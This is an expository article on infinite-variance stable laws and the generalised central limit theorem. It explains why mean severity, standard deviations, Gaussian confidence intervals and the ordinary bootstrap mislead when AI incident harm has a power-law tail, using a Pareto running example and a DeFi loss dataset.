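# Infinite-variance stable laws and average-based measures of AI incident severity

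## Averages, variance and heavy tails

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or helped to cause harm. Several public databases collect reports of these incidents, and their readers usually want to know whether things are getting better or worse. They would naturally take a fall in mean severity, the average amount of harm per incident, as a sign that incidents have become milder.

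Whether a fall in mean severity shows that AI incidents are becoming less harmful depends mostly on the largest incidents. Adult heights vary little, so a few hundred measurements estimate the mean closely, and adding one very tall person barely changes it. Personal fortunes differ by orders of magnitude, and a single billionaire in a sample can affect the average more than everyone else combined. If harm from AI incidents is distributed like fortunes, the mean may have fallen only because no enormous incident occurred this year. Sums of very heavy-tailed quantities approach distributions called stable laws, all of which have infinite variance except the normal distribution.

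### Frequency, severity and the averages built on them

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of the negative impacts of an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unintended consequences. Frequency is how often incidents happen, per year or per unit of use. Insurers model the two separately, and *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) does the same for companies that sell AI services, with one distribution for the number of events and another for the cost of a single event. Frequency and severity can move in opposite directions, so a firm may have half as many failures as last year but lose more money on them.

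Incident frequency is hard to interpret even without considering severity. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a raw count of incidents depends on the rate of harm per unit of use, the amount of use and the chance that anyone reports the event. In their data on self-driving cars, the monthly count trended slightly upwards while the count per million autonomous miles trended downwards, though neither trend was statistically significant.

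The simplest published measure of severity is the mean loss per incident. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) lists 135 security incidents in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on blockchains) from the first half of 2026. Losses totalled $939.86 million, a mean of about $7.0 million per incident. The median loss was $413,000, and three quarters of the incidents cost no more than $2.60 million. Two attacks, of $292 million and $285 million, account for 61% of the total. Without them, the mean loss for the other 133 incidents is $2.7 million.

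When harm cannot be quantified, analysts often use a severity rating, an ordered label such as 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* charts the number of incidents at each level of harm, by category and over time. A mean of such ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the labels only give an order. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), an analysis of the MIT data, uses the levels only as ordered groups. Ten incidents at level 3 have a mean rating of 3, while nine at level 2 and one at level 5 have a mean of 2.3. If each step up means ten times the harm, the second group does about ten times as much harm as the first, despite its lower mean.

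A severity-weighted total replaces severity labels with numbers that someone has to choose. Abraham and colleagues weighted 75 self-driving incidents 1, 3, 10 or 50 according to their severity rating and added up the weights for each month. The weighted total had a faint upward trend (p = 0.078), while the unweighted count had no detectable trend (p = 0.775). Only three incidents received a weight of 10 and none received 50, but those three account for a sixth of the total weight. Different weights could have produced a different trend. The total also equals the number of incidents times their mean weight, so it has the same problems as the mean.

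Insurers need the expected loss, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives as severity × probability × usage. The severity in that product is also a mean, so if it is wrong by a factor of two, the expected loss is too.

### What the averaging theorems need

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the severities of n incidents, independent of one another and all from one distribution with mean μ. Write X̄ₙ for their sample mean, (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n. By the law of large numbers, the sample mean settles on the true mean as records accumulate:

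X̄ₙ → μ as n → ∞.

The only condition the law of large numbers places on the distribution is that its mean μ be finite. It holds even when the variance is infinite, although convergence is slower. The law does not indicate how close the sample mean X̄ₙ is to μ after 500 or 5,000 records, which anyone comparing this year's mean with last year's needs to know.

The classical central limit theorem fills the gap, at a price. It requires the variance σ² = E[(X − μ)²], the average squared deviation from the mean, to be finite. Then

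√n (X̄ₙ − μ)/σ → N(0, 1),

where N(0, 1) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In words: if one could collect many separate samples of n incidents, the errors of their means would form a bell curve of width σ/√n, whatever the shape of the distribution behind the single incidents. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Put s, the standard deviation of the sample, in place of the unknown σ, and the result is the usual 95% confidence interval, here called the Gaussian interval:

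X̄ₙ ± 1.96 s/√n.

If σ is 5, a thousand records give a margin of about 0.31 either way, and four thousand records give half that.

Any finite list of numbers has a finite standard deviation, so a spreadsheet will compute an interval even when σ is infinite, with no sign that anything is wrong. But the theorem that justified the 1.96 no longer applies, and s has no finite value to converge to, so it tends to grow as records accumulate.

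### Power-law tails and the thresholds at 1 and 2

Infinite variance arises most simply from a power-law tail. A severity X has one if, for large x,

P(X > x) ~ c x^(−α),

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The constant c sets the scale. The exponent α (alpha) is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, doubling x cuts the chance of exceeding it by a factor of about 2.8, however large x already is. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, by contrast, going from 10 to 20 cuts the chance by a factor of about 22,000.

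A short integral shows when the variance is finite. In the tail, the probability density (the rate at which P(X > x) falls) is about αc x^(−α−1). The variance is finite only if the mean of X² is, so take the contribution to that mean from severities between some point u, where the power law has set in, and a larger value M:

∫ x² · αc x^(−α−1) dx = αc ∫ x^(1−α) dx = αc [M^(2−α) − u^(2−α)]/(2 − α).

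As M grows, the term in M shrinks to zero if α is above 2, so the contribution stays finite. If α is below 2, the contribution grows without limit. At α = 2 the formula becomes 2c ln(M/u), which also grows without limit, though very slowly. The variance is therefore infinite for every α of 2 or less. The same calculation with x in place of x² gives αc ∫ x^(−α) dx, which stays finite only when α is above 1. The mean is therefore infinite when α is 1 or less, and the law of large numbers no longer applies because the sample average has no finite μ to converge to.

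A distribution can have an infinite mean even though every sample drawn from it has a finite average. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates this with solar flares. If flares are sampled repeatedly, the average will occasionally be huge, so the average of one sample is a poor guide to the next. Newman fitted power laws to twelve quantities, including word frequencies and city populations. Eight of the fits have a tail index below 2, and three of those, including the one for solar flares, have an index below 1. (Newman reports the exponent of the density, which is one higher than the tail index.) He regards some of the twelve as unconfirmed power laws.

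The Gaussian interval does not strictly require finite variance, as Hall and Wang (2004) note in *Exact convergence rate and leading term in central limit theorem*. Giné, Götze and Mason proved in 1997 that the error of the sample mean, divided by its estimated standard error, approaches a standard normal distribution exactly when the data come from the "domain of attraction of the normal law". This domain contains the distributions whose sums approach the normal after a suitable shift and rescaling. It includes every distribution with finite variance and a few without, such as those with a power-law tail with α exactly 2, because the logarithm above grows slowly. Distributions with a power-law tail with α below 2 are outside the domain.

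"Heavy-tailed" is a weaker condition than "infinite variance", though writers often treat the two as the same. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed for every α, including α = 3 and 10, where the variance is finite. So is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal. Its tail falls faster than any power of x but more slowly than any exponential, and its mean and variance are always finite. They can still be large. For example, a lognormal with median 1 whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2 has a mean of about 7.4 and a standard deviation of about 54.

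A modeller who fits a lognormal or gamma distribution to all incidents has assumed a finite variance before looking at any data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* suggests the lognormal or the light-tailed gamma for the cost of an ordinary event. For catastrophes, it suggests the generalised Pareto distribution, which is the standard model for amounts above a high threshold and can have finite or infinite variance.

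### A running example

The running example is a Pareto distribution of severity X with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5, so the power law P(X > x) = x^(−1.5) holds exactly for all x of 1 or more. The unit could be a thousand dollars or a million dollars. About one incident in 32 exceeds 10, one in 1,000 exceeds 100, and about one in 32,000 exceeds 1,000.

If incident severity follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 1.5, the mean is α/(α − 1) = 3 and the median is 2^(1/α), about 1.59. About four incidents in five are milder than the mean. The mean is finite, but the variance is infinite. Incidents no larger than M contribute 3(1 − 1/√M) to the mean and 3(√M − 1) to the mean of the squares. As M rises from 100 to 10,000, the first contribution rises only from 2.7 to 2.97, while the second rises from 27 to 297 and continues to grow without limit as M increases.

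Changes in reporting can shift this mean substantially even when the harm stays the same. Abraham and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, captures too few minor events. Suppose a database misses every incident with a severity below 2. The recorded incidents then follow a Pareto distribution with the same tail index and a minimum of 2, so their mean is 6. If reporting improves until the database captures every incident, the mean falls to 3, and a dashboard would show severity falling by half. A larger sample does not correct this kind of error, which would also occur with a light tail.

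The example also gives a formula for how much of the harm the worst incidents do. Incidents worse than x make up a fraction p = x^(−α) of all incidents, and they carry a fraction x^(1−α) of all harm. Eliminating x gives

share of harm = p^(1 − 1/α).

Newman derives the same relation for wealth. In the running example, the worst 1% of incidents, those with severity above about 21.5, account for 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of all harm. With α = 1.2, they account for about 46%. These are long-run shares, and the share in a single year's records may be well above or below them.

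| Tail index α (minimum 1) | Median | Mean | Variance | Long-run share of harm from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | infinite | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 3 | infinite | 22% |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 6 | infinite | 46% |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | infinite | approaches 100% |

When α falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the median rises by about an eighth and the mean doubles. An analyst who looked only at ordinary incidents would have trouble telling the two cases apart, because most of the difference in the mean comes from incidents that a small database may not yet contain.

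## Stable laws and the limit theorem behind them

If severity has a power-law tail with α below 2, the distribution of total harm from many incidents approaches the shape of a non-normal stable law, rather than the bell curve of the classical central limit theorem. The French mathematician Paul Lévy characterised the stable laws, a family that includes the bell curve, in the 1920s while studying sums of independent quantities. The mean is the total divided by the number of incidents, so its distribution has the same shape as the total's.

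### Stability under addition

The sum of two independent normal variables is normal again. Nolan (2018), in *Stable Distributions*, turns this property into a definition. A random variable X is stable if, for two independent copies X₁ and X₂ and any positive constants a and b,

aX₁ + bX₂ has the same distribution as cX + d

for some positive c and some d. Adding copies may stretch or shift the distribution, but its shape stays the same. For a normal variable the variances add, so c² = a² + b². The other stable laws replace the square with a smaller power:

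c^α = a^α + b^α, where 0 < α ≤ 2.

If we take a = b = 1 and repeat the step, the sum of n copies has the same distribution as n^(1/α) X plus a shift. When α = 2, the scaling factor is √n, so the sum of a thousand copies is spread about 32 times as widely as one copy. The factor rises to 100 when α = 1.5 and to 1,000 when α = 1.

Few distributions are stable. The sum of independent gamma variables with a common scale is also gamma, but its shape parameter grows with each added term, so the gamma distribution is not stable. The Pareto distribution is not stable either, because it is densest at its minimum, while the total for two incidents from the running example has a minimum of 2 and is rarely very close to it.

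### Four parameters

Most stable laws have no simple formula for their density. They do have one for their characteristic function, φ(u) = E[exp(iuX)], where i is the square root of −1. This function determines the distribution completely, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of their separate characteristic functions. For a stable law with α ≠ 1,

φ(u) = exp(−γ^α |u|^α [1 − iβ tan(πα/2) sign(u)] + iδu),

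and for α = 1,

φ(u) = exp(−γ|u| [1 + iβ (2/π) sign(u) ln|u|] + iδu).

Stability follows from the form of φ. The sum of n independent copies of the variable has characteristic function φ^n, whose exponent is n times that of φ, so γ^α becomes nγ^α and δ becomes nδ. The sum therefore has scale n^(1/α) γ and location nδ, with α and β unchanged.

The same formula shows why α cannot exceed 2. The second derivative of φ at zero equals −E[X²]. If, for example, α were 3 and δ were zero, that derivative would be zero, so X would always equal zero. But then φ would be 1 everywhere, which contradicts the formula.

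The index α controls how heavy the tails are. In the symmetric case, lowering α makes the tails heavier, the central peak higher and the flanks lower. The skewness parameter β runs from −1 to 1. The distribution is symmetric when β is 0, and its right tail is heavier when β is positive. β differs from the textbook skewness coefficient, which requires a third moment, because the normal is the only stable law that has one. The effect of β fades as α approaches 2, and is barely visible in Nolan's plots for α = 1.9. The scale γ stretches the distribution and the location δ shifts it. Every stable law has a smooth density with a single peak.

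Software and papers disagree about what these parameters mean. Nolan lists eleven parametrisations and mentions a 1981 paper by Hall on the "comedy of errors" they have caused. The formulas above are Nolan's 1-parametrisation, in which δ is the mean whenever α is above 1. The 0-parametrisation, which Nolan recommends for numerical work because it varies smoothly as α passes through 1, has a different location:

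δ₀ = δ + βγ tan(πα/2) for α ≠ 1.

With α = 1.5 and β = 1, the tangent is −1, so δ₀ lies one scale unit below the mean. With α = 1.1 and the same β, it lies 6.3 units below. When α is 1 or less, there is no finite mean, so neither location parameter can equal it. The scale γ can also be misread, because at α = 2 the standard deviation is √2 γ rather than γ.

The sign of β is also easy to confuse because it depends on the convention. *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Berkes, 2016) uses Lévy's old notation, in which β is −1 for the limit of sums of positive quantities. Under Nolan's convention, which this reference follows, β is +1 for the same limit.

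### The three cases with closed formulas

The only stable laws with known densities in elementary functions are the normal, Cauchy and Lévy distributions and the mirror image of the Lévy. The table gives their standard forms, with Nolan's tail probabilities.

| | Normal | Cauchy | Lévy |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| β | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Density | exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) | 1/[π(1 + x²)] | exp(−1/(2x))/[√(2π) x^(3/2)], x > 0 |
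| Distribution of the sum of n copies | √n X | nX | n²X |
| P(X > 1) | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.683 |
| P(X > 3) | 0.0013 | 0.102 | 0.436 |
| P(X > 5) | 0.0000003 | 0.063 | 0.345 |

The standard Cauchy density looks like a bell curve near the centre, but values above 3 are about 76 times as common as under the standard normal. A Cauchy variable X has characteristic function exp(−|u|), so the sum of n independent copies has characteristic function exp(−n|u|), which is also that of nX. Dividing the sum by n therefore gives an average with the same distribution as X, so the average of a million Cauchy variables is as scattered as a single one.

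The Lévy distribution is the distribution of 1/Z² when Z is standard normal, so it takes only positive values, and very large ones occur when Z is close to zero. If X has this distribution, the sum of n independent copies of X has the same distribution as n²X. Their average therefore has the distribution of nX, so it tends to grow as more data are collected. Some authors call every stable law a "Lévy distribution", but Nolan reserves the name for this one.

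### How β divides the tail weight

For every α below 2, the tails of a stable law are power laws, apart from one tail when β is 1 or −1. As x grows,

P(X > x) ~ c_α (1 + β) γ^α x^(−α),

P(X < −x) ~ c_α (1 − β) γ^α x^(−α),

where c_α = sin(πα/2) Γ(α)/π and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The right tail thus holds a share (1 + β)/2 of the total tail weight. With β = 0 the two sides are equally heavy, and with β = 0.5 extreme values are three times as common on the right as on the left. With β = 1 the left tail has no power-law part at all. It still extends to minus infinity if α is 1 or more, but falls off very fast; if α is below 1, it ends at δ.

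For the standard Cauchy distribution c_α is 1/π, so the formula gives a 0.0637 probability of exceeding 5, compared with an exact value of 0.0628. For the Lévy distribution it gives 0.357, compared with 0.345. The approximation is not always this accurate so near the centre, and Nolan warns that the point where it becomes useful depends on all four parameters. The constant c_α falls from about 0.20 at α = 1.5 to about 0.05 at α = 1.9 and zero at α = 2, where the power-law tail disappears and the law becomes normal.

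With these tails, E[|X|^p] is finite only when p is below α, so the normal is the only stable law with a finite variance.

### The generalised central limit theorem

Let Sₙ be the sum of n independent copies of X. Suppose that (Sₙ − bₙ)/aₙ, for some centring bₙ and scale aₙ, approaches a limit Z that is not a constant. By the generalised central limit theorem, Z must be stable, and every stable law is the limit of some such sum. Applying the theorem to incidents means assuming that their severities are independent and come from a single distribution. Severities could be dependent if one faulty model is behind many products, and their distribution could shift if people change how they use AI systems.

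A simple argument shows why only stable laws can appear. Consider 2n incidents split into two independent batches of n. If n is large, each batch's total is approximately a shifted and rescaled copy of Z. The grand total is also a sum of many incidents, so it must be such a copy too. Adding two independent copies of Z therefore leaves its shape unchanged, as the definition of stability requires. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, develops this idea into a short but not rigorous derivation. Amir derives the distribution of a sum of n × m terms in two ways and requires the answer to depend only on the product. This leads to a differential equation whose solutions are the stable characteristic functions, with aₙ proportional to n^(1/α).

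Which stable law appears depends on the tails of X. Janson (2011), in *Stable distributions*, gives the exact conditions. For α below 2, X belongs to the domain of attraction of an α-stable law if and only if:

- P(|X| > x) falls like x^(−α), apart from a factor that varies more slowly than any power of x, such as a logarithm;
- the right tail's share of the tail probability, P(X > x)/P(|X| > x), approaches some limit p.

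The limit then has β = 2p − 1. *Generalised central limit theorems for growth rate distribution of complex systems* (2013) states that α, the index of the stable law, equals the tail index up to 2 and stays at 2 for larger tail indices. Sums of severities with a tail index of 3 have a normal limit, since no stable law has α = 3.

The growth rate n^(1/α) comes from the largest incidents. If P(X > x) is about cx^(−α), then among n incidents the expected number above x is about ncx^(−α). This equals 1 at x = (cn)^(1/α), so the worst of n incidents typically has a severity of order n^(1/α). The incidents below that level have a mean square of order n^((2−α)/α), by the integral used earlier to find when the variance is finite. The variance of their sum is n times as large, of order n^(2/α), so its standard deviation is of order n^(1/α). The worst incident and the scatter of the sum of the others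 therefore grow at the same rate, and the worst incident never becomes negligible. With a tail index above 2, the scatter grows like √n, faster than the worst incident, so the worst incident's share of the fluctuation tends to zero.

In the running example, n^(1/α) is n^(2/3). For a thousand incidents, n^(2/3) is 100 and √n is about 32. For a million incidents, they are 10,000 and 1,000.

The centring also depends on α. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and mean μ, where μ is finite, Janson's results and the classical theorem give:

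| Tail index of severity | Subtract from Sₙ | Divide by | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | nothing | n^(1/α) | stable, same α, β = 1, always positive |
| 1 | n ln n | n | stable, α = 1, β = 1 |
| between 1 and 2 | nμ | n^(1/α) | stable, same α, β = 1 |
| 2 | nμ | √(n ln n) | normal |
| above 2 | nμ | √n | normal |

When α is below 1, the total needs no centring because it grows faster than n. Amir notes that the sum and its largest term then scale in the same way, so rare events dominate the total no matter how many incidents it includes. At α = 1, the average grows like ln n, rising by about 6.9 between a thousand incidents and a million.

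Infinite variance alone does not guarantee a limit law. In the St Petersburg game, a player wins 2^k with probability 2^(−k) for k = 1, 2, 3, .... The tail falls in steps, so x P(X > x) keeps swinging between 1 and 2 as x grows. Berkes explains that the total winnings have no limit law under any centring and scaling. Each time the number of games doubles, the distribution of the rescaled total moves through a family of shapes and returns to its starting shape.

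Lévy had already described the general pattern in 1935, in a passage that Berkes translates. He pointed out that altering a power-law tail within widely separated ranges of x does not affect the limit when α is 2, but that when α is below 2, each alteration eventually disturbs the sum as n grows. Lévy gave the criterion for a normal limit in the same paper, and Boris Gnedenko and Wolfgang Doeblin independently found the criterion for the other stable laws. *Probability distributions generated by fractional diffusion equations* (2007) lists the book by Gnedenko and Andrey Kolmogorov, published in 1949 and in English in 1954, among the classical accounts.

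### Why one-sided harm gives β = 1

Severity is never negative, so P(X < −x) is zero for every positive x. All the tail weight is therefore on the right, so p = 1 and β = 2p − 1 = 1. This holds for any unit of harm and any distribution of ordinary incidents.

For a tail P(X > x) ~ cx^(−α) with α between 1 and 2, Janson gives the scale of the limit as

γ = [c Γ(1 − α) cos(πα/2)]^(1/α).

In the running example c is 1 and α is 1.5. The gamma function contributes −3.545 and the cosine −0.707, so γ = 2.507^(2/3), or about 1.85. Since the mean severity is 3,

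(Sₙ − 3n)/n^(2/3) → Z,

where Z is stable with α = 1.5, β = 1, scale 1.85 and mean 0. The total severity of a thousand incidents is then approximately 3,000 + 100Z.

Putting this scale into the tail formula gives P(Z > x) ~ x^(−1.5), the same tail as a single incident has. The tails match because one incident with a severity of about 100x is enough to push the total 100x above its expected value. The chance that at least one incident in a thousand is that severe is roughly 1,000 × (100x)^(−1.5), which equals x^(−1.5).

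The left tail is much thinner than the right, because a total can fall far short of its mean only if many incidents are mild together. Janson's formula for E[exp(−tZ)], which is finite for every positive t, implies the bound P(Z < −x) ≤ exp(−0.0118x³). Under the stable approximation, a thousand incidents have about a 3% chance of a total above 4,000 but less than one chance in 100,000 of a total below 2,000. Moderate shortfalls are still the usual outcome, since Nolan gives the probability that a stable variable with β = 1 and α between 1 and 2 falls below its mean as 1/α, which puts about two totals in three below 3,000.

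Z can take any negative value, even though no incident does negative harm, because the total is centred. Each incident has a severity of at least 1, so Sₙ is at least n and the rescaled total is at least −2n^(1/3). This lower limit is −20 for a thousand incidents and −200 for a million, and it decreases without bound as n grows.

### Single incidents need not be stable

The limit theorem concerns the sum of many severities, so it does not imply that severity itself follows a stable law. In the running example, severity is Pareto-distributed, and only the total of many incidents is approximately stable.

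Severity with a finite mean cannot be stable. Janson shows that a stable variable is always positive only if α is below 1, β is 1 and δ is not negative. An analyst who fits a stable law with α = 1.5 to a list of losses therefore assigns some probability to negative harm. The theorem requires only a power-law tail, which is a much weaker assumption.

Amir illustrates the difference with a simulation. Each term is U^−2, where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, so the terms follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 0.5. This distribution is not stable, but the running sum of the terms approaches the Lévy distribution. A plot of the sum against the number of terms looks like a staircase with a few huge steps. Magnifying a stretch that looks flat reveals another staircase.

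The power law may also apply to only a small part of the data. Suppose that 99 incidents in 100 follow some distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the other follows the running example. The tail is then 0.01x^(−1.5), and the limit still has α = 1.5 and β = 1, but its scale falls from 1.85 to about 0.086. The theorem does not specify how many incidents are needed before the limit is a good approximation. Here the scale of the power-law part, 0.086n^(2/3), exceeds that of the ordinary scatter only after about 300,000 incidents. In a smaller database, most totals would look roughly normal, with an occasional total far outside the bell curve.

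Errors in valuing harm do not necessarily change the tail index either. Janson multiplies each term by an independent, nonnegative random factor Y. If E[Y^α] is finite, α and β stay the same and the scale of the limit is multiplied by (E[Y^α])^(1/α). In the running example, if assessors are equally likely to double or halve the true loss, the scale rises by about 36% and the tail index remains 1.5.

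### Stable laws and Lévy processes

A Lévy process is a much more general object than a stable law, though writers sometimes treat the two terms as synonyms. A stable law is the distribution of a single number, such as a year's total harm, while a Lévy process is a random path through time, such as cumulative harm since the start of the year. The path starts at zero, its changes over separate periods are independent, and the distribution of a change depends only on the length of the period.

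Janson notes that Lévy processes correspond one to one with infinitely divisible distributions. A distribution is infinitely divisible if, for every n, it is the distribution of a sum of n independent and identically distributed parts. Stable laws are infinitely divisible because each part follows a scaled-down version of the same law. The Poisson and gamma distributions are also infinitely divisible, but they are not stable.

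Suppose incidents occur independently at a steady average rate of 1,000 a year, with severities from the running example. Cumulative harm is then a Lévy process, but not a stable one. In about nine hours out of ten, no incident occurs and the change is exactly zero, whereas a stable law has a smooth density, so no single value has positive probability. Over long periods, the distribution of the centred and rescaled total approaches the stable law with α = 1.5. Changes in a stable process would have that shape over any period, whether an hour or a decade, with a scale proportional to the length of the period to the power 1/α.

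Many Lévy processes have finite variance, including Brownian motion, whose changes are normally distributed, and tempered stable processes, whose largest jumps are much rarer than those of stable processes. Modelling cumulative harm as a Lévy process therefore does not determine the tail index of severity.

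## What infinite variance does to averages and confidence intervals

If severity has a tail index α between 1 and 2, its mean exists and the sample mean converges to it. The stable limit for totals also gives the rate of convergence, which is extremely slow when α is close to 1.

### How slowly the sample mean converges

The scatter of the total grows like n^(1/α). Dividing the total by n gives, for large n,

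X̄ₙ − μ ≈ n^(−(1 − 1/α)) Z,

where Z is the stable variable that describes the centred and rescaled total. Romano and Wolf (1999), in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, give the same rate. Under finite variance the factor is n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes 4 times as many records. For α below 2 it takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as many, which is 8 times at α = 1.5 and 64 times at α = 1.2. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many records under finite variance, 1,000 times at α = 1.5 and a million times at α = 1.2.

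For a Pareto distribution, the worst fraction p of incidents accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of all harm. Setting p = 1/n gives n^(−(1 − 1/α)), so the relative error of the average shrinks at the same rate as the share of harm from the worst 1/n of incidents. A database of n records contains one such incident on average, and often none, so it holds very little information about that part of the mean. With 1,000 records, that part is 10% of the mean at α = 1.5 and 32% at α = 1.2. At α = 1.2, reducing it to 10% takes a million records.

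### Why a typical average is too low

In the running example (minimum 1, α = 1.5, true mean 3), about 37% of samples of 1,000 incidents have no incident above 100. The expected mean of those samples is 2.70, because that is the average of severities up to 100. The other 63% have an expected mean of about 3.17. The errors cancel over all possible samples, so the sample mean is unbiased in the technical sense.

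An analyst has only one sample, though, and most samples have an average below the true mean. As with totals, the proportion that do tends to 1/α, which is five in six at α = 1.2. These underestimates are modest, but the rarer overestimates are occasionally enormous.

The typical shortfall shrinks as the number of records grows. Under the stable approximation, the median sample mean in the running example is about 2.7 for 100 incidents, 2.87 for 1,000 and 2.94 for 10,000. If a database grew from 100 to 10,000 records a year, its annual mean severity would typically rise by about 9%, even if the distribution of severity stayed the same.

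### Why the standard deviation keeps growing

If P(X > x) falls like x^(−α), then P(X² > y) = P(X > √y) falls like y^(−α/2), so the squares have a tail index of α/2, which is below 1. Their sum over n incidents grows like n^(2/α), so the sample variance s² grows like n^(2/α − 1). *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (Egger, Ji and Wang, 2026) derives this rate for the variance estimates in regressions of trade between countries. In the running example, s is typically about 3.6 for 100 incidents, 6.2 for 1,000 and 22 for a million.

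The Gaussian interval still narrows even though the sample standard deviation s grows with n. Its margin, 1.96 s/√n, shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/α)), the same rate as the error of the sample mean. The interval fails because s and the sample mean depend on the same few incidents.

In about 37% of samples of 100 incidents from the running example, no severity exceeds 21.5. Severities below that level have a mean of 2.38 and a standard deviation of 2.32, so a typical sample of this kind gives a confidence interval from 1.92 to 2.83, which excludes the true mean of 3. Missing the large incidents both lowers the average and narrows the interval.

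A very large incident raises both the sample mean and the margin of error. Suppose one incident has severity 500 and the other 99 average 2.7. The sample mean is then about 7.7, more than twice the true mean of 3, and the margin is about 9.8. The interval runs from −2.1 to 17.4, so it contains the true mean, but it also includes negative severities, which are impossible.

The same arithmetic shows why the interval rarely lies entirely above the true mean. If K equally large incidents of size L dwarf all the others, they raise the sample mean by about KL/n, and the standard error is about √K L/n. The sample mean is then about √K standard errors too high, which exceeds the 1.96 needed to put the whole interval above the true mean only when K is at least 4. When the interval misses the true mean, it therefore usually lies entirely below it.

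### Coverage in simulations

The coverage of an interval is the proportion of samples in which it contains the true mean. Romano and Wolf simulated 1,000 samples of 100 observations from each of several distributions and recorded the coverage of the usual 95% interval. The table shows their results next to the rates derived above. The Pareto distributions have minimum 1, as in the running example.

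| Tail index α | Records needed to halve the error | Large-sample chance that a one-sided mean is too low | Coverage, one-sided Pareto | Coverage, symmetric stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 4.3 times | 53% | 80% | 94% |
| 1.7 | 5.4 times | 59% | 75% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 67% | 68% | 92% |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 77% | 52% | 98% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 91% | 24% | 98% |

With 1,000 repetitions, chance can move a coverage figure by up to about three percentage points either way, much less than the gap between the last two columns. When the tails are equally heavy on both sides, coverage stays near 95% even at α = 1.1, although the intervals are wide. Coverage falls far below 95% when all the extreme values are on one side, as they are for harm.

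A sample of 100 is small, and some of this shortfall would occur under finite variance too. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, simulated a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2.5, which has finite variance. A test that should reject the true mean 5% of the time rejected it 13.6% of the time with 50 observations, 11.5% with 100 and 7.9% with 500. The corresponding 95% confidence intervals covered the true mean about 86% of the time with 50 observations and 92% with 500, and coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows.

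For α below 2, no theorem guarantees that coverage will reach 95%. Egger and colleagues simulated trade among 50, 75 and 100 countries, with one-sided Pareto shocks to the flow between each pair. At α = 1.2, the usual interval for a regression coefficient had coverage of 80.3% with 2,450 pairs, 79.9% with 5,550 and 80.7% with 9,900. These levels do not carry over to mean severity, because a regression coefficient is not a simple mean, but they barely changed when the number of pairs quadrupled.

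### The limit of the t-statistic

The Gaussian interval contains μ when the t-statistic,

T = (X̄ₙ − μ)/(s/√n),

lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

Logan, Mallows and colleagues (1973), in *Limit Distributions of Self-Normalized Sums*, studied power-law tails with α below 2. They divided the sum of n centred quantities by the square root of the sum of their squares, a ratio that has the same limit as T. The numerator and denominator both grow like n^(1/α), so the ratio still has a limiting distribution, but it is not normal. Its density depends on α and on how the tail weight divides between the two sides. If the two tails balance, the density is symmetric. Otherwise it is asymmetric, but only beyond ±1, the region that contains the cut-offs at ±1.96.

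Logan and colleagues suggested that the t-statistic might have a normal limit only when the data are in the normal law's domain of attraction. This remained unproven for asymmetric data until Giné, Götze and Mason (1997) proved it in *When Is the Student t-Statistic Asymptotically Standard Normal?*. They used O'Brien's 1980 result that data are in this domain exactly when the largest observation becomes negligible compared with the square root of the sum of squares, which doesn't happen when α is below 2. In simulated experiments with 4,000 units and a tail index of 1.5, Chen, Kiesel and Woody (2026), in *Studentized inference in randomized experiments when a few units dominate the outcome*, found that the largest unit typically accounted for 29% to 38% of the total squared deviation.

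Giné and colleagues also show that the limiting distribution of T has tails at least as thin as those of some normal distribution. Extreme values of T are therefore rare, and with α between 1 and 2 the coverage of the interval settles at a level above zero that depends on α and β. An analyst who knew both could replace 1.96 with the correct cut-offs, but Romano and Wolf point out that the limiting distribution depends on them in a complicated way, which makes estimating it directly unattractive.

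### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap does not assume a bell curve, so it seems to avoid the problem. An analyst draws n records at random, with replacement, from the n in the database and computes their mean. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of means, and its spread estimates the uncertainty in the original mean.

Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap can fail when severity has infinite variance and its sums approach a stable law. As the sample grows, the distribution of the resampled means approaches a random limit instead of the stable law, so two analysts with equally large databases from the same source would get bootstrap distributions of different shapes. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a weak form of the bootstrap requires data in the normal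 law's domain of attraction.

Cornea and Davidson (2012), in *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, trace the bootstrap's failure to the extreme observations, which determine the sample mean and which resampling reproduces badly. The 135 decentralised-finance incidents illustrate this, because two attacks of nearly equal size caused most of the losses. About 13% of resamples contain neither attack, and their means average $2.7 million. With one copy of either attack the average is about $4.8 million, with two copies $7.0 million, and with three $9.1 million. The spread of the bootstrap distribution therefore mostly reflects how many copies of these two attacks each resample contains. No resample can include a loss above $292 million, the largest on record in this dataset, however likely such a loss may be next year.

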